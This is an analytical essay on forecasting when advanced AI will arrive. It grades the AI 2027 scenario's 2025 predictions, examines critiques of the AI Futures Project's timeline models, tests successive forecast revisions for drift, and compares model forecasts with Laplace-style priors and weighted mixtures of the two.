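For each numerical prediction, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates a pace of progress, which is 1 if events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 if they moved half as fast. Some predictions did much better than others:

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
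| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18bn | About $20bn |
| OpenAI reaches a $500bn valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of METR's time horizon at 80% success | Two different curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

The estimate of the overall pace, about 65%, depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The mean over all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. The preferred method averages within each category first, so that computing power doesn't dominate, and gives 58% to 66%.

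That choice moves the forecast by nearly a year. In the scenario, the rapid acceleration begins about 21 months after publication. At 84% of the predicted pace, it would begin after 25 months, in spring 2027, and at 58%, after 36 months, in spring 2028.

The 15 predictions also amount to far fewer than 15 independent tests, because they cover one year in one industry, and the same investment pays for data centres and raises company valuations. If each pair had a correlation of 0.4, the 15 would be as informative as 2.3 independent predictions.

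The grading also did not compare the scenario with a simple rule. The best SWE-bench score at the outset was 72%. A forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 percentage points, while the scenario missed by 10.5.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of AI progress from 65% of the scenario's pace to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as the working figure. Part of the increase came from a new grading method that left out older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which progress had been surprisingly slow. The increase is therefore poor evidence that AI was catching up with the scenario.

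The scenario differs from a trend line by predicting that AI will greatly speed up AI research. As with the constant and accelerating curves in the previous section, the first year's outcomes can fit that prediction and steady growth about equally well, so even perfect accuracy for 2025 would be little evidence about 2027.

The indicator closest to the claim is how much AI already speeds up AI research. The authors graded this speed-up as well behind the scenario, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. But in November 2026, three months after settling on 75%, they concluded from new evidence that it was five months ahead of the scenario. A forecaster who had relied on the overall grade would have wrongly predicted that the speed-up was behind.

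Time horizons are no easier to interpret. If AI were progressing at the scenario's speed, the horizon at 80% success at the end of 2026 should be about three working weeks under the scenario's original model and about a year under a newer one. A measured horizon of three months would therefore be far ahead of schedule under the original model and far behind under the newer one.

### The model behind the scenario

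Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the computer model that supported the scenario's dates. It forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding work of an AI company's researchers much faster and more cheaply than they do. The simpler of its two versions has four steps:

1. Start from the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time in early 2025, which the model sets at 15 minutes.
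2. Draw a doubling time, typically 4.5 months, and decide at random whether it stays constant or each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
3. Find when the horizon reaches the level of a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's typical value was 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland's was ten years.
4. Add some months for the system to become cheap, and shorten the wait to allow for AI's help with research.

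Repeating this many times with different draws produces a distribution of arrival dates. The second version, which the authors preferred, first estimates when AI will reach its ceiling on the research benchmark RE-Bench. It then extends the horizon to a lower level and adds the time needed to close several remaining gaps between benchmark tasks and real engineering.

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym published a long critique of the code. His main target was the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, then n doublings take

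4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

which never exceeds 45, however large n is. Going from 15 minutes to ten years of work (20,000 hours) requires 16.3 doublings and takes 37 months. Suppose instead that the AI of 2025 could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds. It would then need 52 doublings, but these would take just under 45 months. Making the starting point 60 billion times worse delays the arrival by eight months, while with a constant doubling time it would cause a delay of 13 years.

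With the nanosecond start, the full model's most common arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035 because many runs don't use the accelerating curve. In the runs that do, the measured level of AI ability hardly affects the predicted arrival date.

The critic's second complaint was that the model had too many parameters for the data to determine. METR's series then had 11 data points. By his count, the full accelerating curve has six parameters, not counting the delays, and the preferred version has about 14. He fitted two curves with three parameters each, and both matched the history almost equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

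When he also ran the model backwards, it implied that help from AI had made AI research about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup was 3% to 30%. The simulation used date ranges that each forecaster simply chose, not the RE-Bench curve that had been fitted and published.

### The reply and the later model

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, accepted several of these points and paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had circulated didn't show a typical run of the model, which is why the later grading had to use two curves. They also conceded that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary.

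But they defended the model's approach, arguing that leaving out every factor without good data would mean ignoring some of the most important ones, such as AI's contribution to research. They also thought it reasonable to expect acceleration at long horizons, because moving from tasks that take 100 years to tasks that take 1,000 probably requires fewer new skills than moving from one day to ten. They called their model the least bad available and asked which alternative the critic would rely on.

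As the critic showed, the data don't show which curve is right, but anyone who needs a date still has to choose one. The resulting forecast consists mostly of the forecasters' judgements, with a calculation that makes them consistent with each other, so it deserves about as much trust as those judgements do.

The calculation still matters because mistakes in it can change the forecast. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median date for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

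In December 2025 the group replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This milestone is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally used METR's time horizon to set the requirement for the milestone. The AI Futures Project later acknowledged two serious weaknesses in that method. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend in time horizons will accelerate.

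The August 2026 version therefore added two alternatives, one using AI companies' revenue and the other using "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain the second with a three-parameter formula:

months to arrival = doubling time × log₂[(final uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, final uplift at 20 and the doubling time of (uplift − 1) at five months. Growing (uplift − 1) from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

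This model is easier to check than the old one, and it shows how much the forecast depends on uncertain inputs. A METR study measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because enthusiastic users of AI were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to May 2029. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of two months. Adjusting for one model that was unusually good for its date lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months, which gives November 2027 with Kokotajlo's other values.

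Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all led to similar dates, and took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But this agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasters, because he guessed the parameters for all three methods himself and the methods share the rest of the model. Kokotajlo and his coauthors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but may still have been biased without noticing.

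### Do the revisions drift?

A forecaster's changes of mind can provide evidence about how reliable they are, even when the event hasn't happened. A forecaster who updates consistently should expect the probability they state next year to equal, on average, the one they state today. If someone gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 but already expects to say 40% next year, they should say 40% now.

In 1987, Nordhaus proposed a test that compares successive forecasts of the same event and checks whether one revision helps to predict the next. It shouldn't, and a run of revisions in the same direction suggests that the forecaster is taking in news too slowly.

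AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median AGI dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland have given since 2018, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds another revision. These are the main ones:

| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
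| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The full lists contain nine changes for each man. For both, six of the eight pairs of neighbouring changes go in the same direction. This is inconclusive evidence of slow updating, because random directions would produce six or more such pairs about 14% of the time. The size of the changes is also inconclusive. Lifland's median moved 27 years earlier over the nine revisions, an average of three years each, with a standard error of 1.6. The average is 1.8 times its standard error, below the 2.3 required by a two-sided test at the 5% level with so few revisions.

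The second record adds little evidence to the first, since the two men work together and respond to the same news. The early entries are also rough. Kokotajlo's date of 2070 is inferred from a single probability he gave on Metaculus, and his figure for November 2020 refers to a "point of no return", not to AGI. There is also a selection effect, because *AI 2027* drew attention to two people whose dates had already become much earlier, while forecasters whose dates stayed at 2060 had less reason to publish a list of them.

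Medians are awkward for this test because they can drift predictably even when the forecaster is consistent. If a forecaster believes that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving every year, their median is always 6.6 years away, so each year without AGI moves it back by a year. The forecaster is still consistent because these small delays balance the chance of a sudden arrival. Probabilities for a fixed date avoid the problem, but few forecasters publish them regularly.

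In 2021, Augenblick and Rabin published a second test for use with probabilities. It compares the sum of the squared changes in a probability p with the fall in p(1 − p), which measures the remaining uncertainty. On average the two should be equal. If a forecaster goes from 30% to 50% and back twice, the squared changes add up to 0.16 but uncertainty has not fallen. This suggests overreaction to noise.

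The equality holds only on average over many forecasts, and a single change may be no test. A move from 50% to 80% has a squared change of 0.09 and lowers uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.16, also by 0.09. The two match for any move from 50%, even a rash one. Uncertainty can also rise for good reasons. When a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow its forecast, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that signs of slower progress might widen the forecast by spreading the possible dates over more years.

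Metaculus's community median can also shift because forecasters join or leave, even if nobody has changed their mind.

### The revision of November 2026

The group's latest revision allows a more precise check of its model, which had assigned a probability to what happened. In the investigation of Anthropic described in the previous section, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the roughly twofold acceleration to AI and considered any acceleration from 1.3-fold to threefold plausible. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this amounts to a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such an acceleration by November below 4%.

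A result like that should shift belief towards other models quickly. Suppose a forecaster had been 90% confident in the model and had given the other 10% to an alternative under which an acceleration of this size had a 40% chance. If the model's figure was 4%, the alternative's share rises to

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 53%

All the authors now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, gave such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

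One method keeps the existing model but uses only the simulation runs that match the reported acceleration, which gives a median forecast of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The filtered result deserves the least weight because it relies on a few unusual runs of a model that had just failed to predict the acceleration.

The evidence is also uncertain. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say by how much.

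*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several other people revising their forecasts at the same time. They were responding to the same report, so if METR's estimate is wrong, many of these forecasts will be wrong too.

### Priors that use only the waiting time

The simplest alternative to such a model ignores benchmarks and counts how long people have tried to build advanced AI without success. Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success p, and considers every value of p equally plausible at the start. After n failures, the chance of no success in the next m trials is

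∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

so the chance of at least one success is m / (n + m + 1). The field's founding workshop took place at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. By the summer of 2026, 70 years had passed, which gives AGI a chance of 1/72, or 1.4%, in the following year and 4/75, or 5.3%, by 2030.

An obvious flaw is that the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the very first year. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed "semi-informative priors", which let the forecaster choose that first chance. If it is 1/N, the chance of success within the next m trials becomes

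m / (N + n + m − 1)

and Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. Davidson's central choice for yearly trials was about 1/300, which he based on comparisons such as how often researchers have achieved other ambitious goals.

Both methods depend heavily on when the count begins:

| Start of the count | Chance in first year | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, Dartmouth workshop | 1/300 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
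| 1956, Dartmouth workshop | 1/2 | 1.4% | 5.3% | 12% |
| 2012, start of the deep-learning boom | 1/2 | 6.3% | 21% | 40% |
| 2022, release of ChatGPT | 1/2 | 17% | 44% | 67% |

If we assume that serious attempts began only in 2022, the estimated chance by 2030 is 40 times the one in the first row. These rules have fewer parameters than the AI Futures Model, but the choice of start date can matter as much as the choice of growth curve in that model.

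The length of a trial also matters. With monthly trials, Laplace's rule gives a 92% chance of success in the first year. After 70 years of failure, however, switching from yearly to monthly trials barely changes the forecast, from 5.3% to 5.4% by 2030. With Davidson's formula, a first-trial chance of 1/300 per month gives 4% by 2030, almost four times the figure for yearly trials. A forecaster who changes the length of the trials therefore has to change the first-trial chance too.

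A trial can also be a unit of effort instead of time. Suppose the computing power of the largest AI training run has doubled 70 times since 1956 and now doubles twice a year. Eight more doublings would follow by 2030, and if each doubling counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 8/79, or about 10%. Davidson used trials of this kind alongside yearly ones, and his central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8%.

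These priors also leave out progress in AI. A forecaster using yearly trials would give the same chance for 2030 even if AI had made no advances since the 1960s. The priors are therefore useful as a cautious starting point but make poor final forecasts.

### Mixing the two

Forecasters who trust neither approach fully can take a weighted average of the two probabilities for the same event and date, as they would with any other pair of forecasts. For Automated Coder, Halstead's parameters gave a model probability of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Laplace's rule with yearly trials since 1956 gives about 5% and 11%. (A prior designed for AGI is probably somewhat low for this easier milestone.)

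| Weight on the model | By January 2030 | By January 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 90% |
| 90% | 64% | 82% |
| 75% | 54% | 70% |
| 50% | 37% | 50% |
| 25% | 21% | 30% |
| 0% | 5% | 11% |

The weight matters much more here than the details of the prior. With equal weights, replacing Laplace's rule with Davidson's initial probability of 1/300 lowers the figure for 2030 from 37% to 35%, and starting the count in 2012 raises it to 44%.

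Halstead himself considered the model overconfident and lowered its probabilities to 60% and 80%. Giving the model a weight of 85% and Laplace's rule 15% would have produced almost the same numbers. Calculating the weight implied by a gut adjustment lets the forecaster judge whether that weight is reasonable. Here, 85% seems high for a model whose structure was still changing every few months.

Averaging the two forecasts' probabilities gives a much earlier median than averaging their median dates. The rule of succession has its median in 2097 and the model has its median before 2030, so the midpoint of the two falls in the early 2060s. An equal mixture of the forecasts reaches 50% in January 2035, with the model contributing 45 percentage points and the rule of succession contributing five.

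The weight should also change as time passes. The model gives a 30% chance that no Automated Coder will exist by January 2030, and the prior gives about 95%. If none exists by then, a forecaster who began with equal weights should lower the model's weight to 24%. This kind of evidence builds up slowly, but it is the closest thing to a direct track record that an arrival forecast can have before the event.

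### How far to trust an explicit model

One argument for explicit models is that other people can find their mistakes. The critic could show that the starting horizon hardly mattered because the code was public. Someone who simply says "around 2030" may be relying on an equally strange assumption without anyone noticing.

Models also let readers see which belief caused a revision. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, partly because he lowered the required time horizon from three years to one after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, a new AI system. A reader who wasn't impressed can restore the three-year requirement and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The example also shows how easily a forecaster's general feeling about AI can influence the numbers put into a model.

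Forecasters who expected fast progress have done well recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of developments and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had mostly underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. This counts against relying on the waiting time alone, but 18 months of progress in one technology provide very few independent outcomes, and none of them was the arrival of advanced AI.

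The most serious objection is that a model may extrapolate the wrong quantity. Naam argues this about METR's time horizon. He credits the AI Futures Project and METR with many accurate predictions, but points out that people build benchmarks from tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while everyday research is messier. If he is right, AI could meet a model's threshold for automated coding by the predicted date while companies still needed their engineers.

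Distrust of a model is a reason to spread the forecast over both earlier and later dates. The original model put the superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland gave 2030 as his own median to allow for unknown errors in the model, and in August 2026 he was pleased that he had. Three months later, he expected AI to replace human researchers altogether, including in coding, by the end of 2027. Mixing the model with a rule of succession would have made his forecast even later, so protecting against this kind of error also requires giving some weight to a model that predicts earlier dates than the preferred one.
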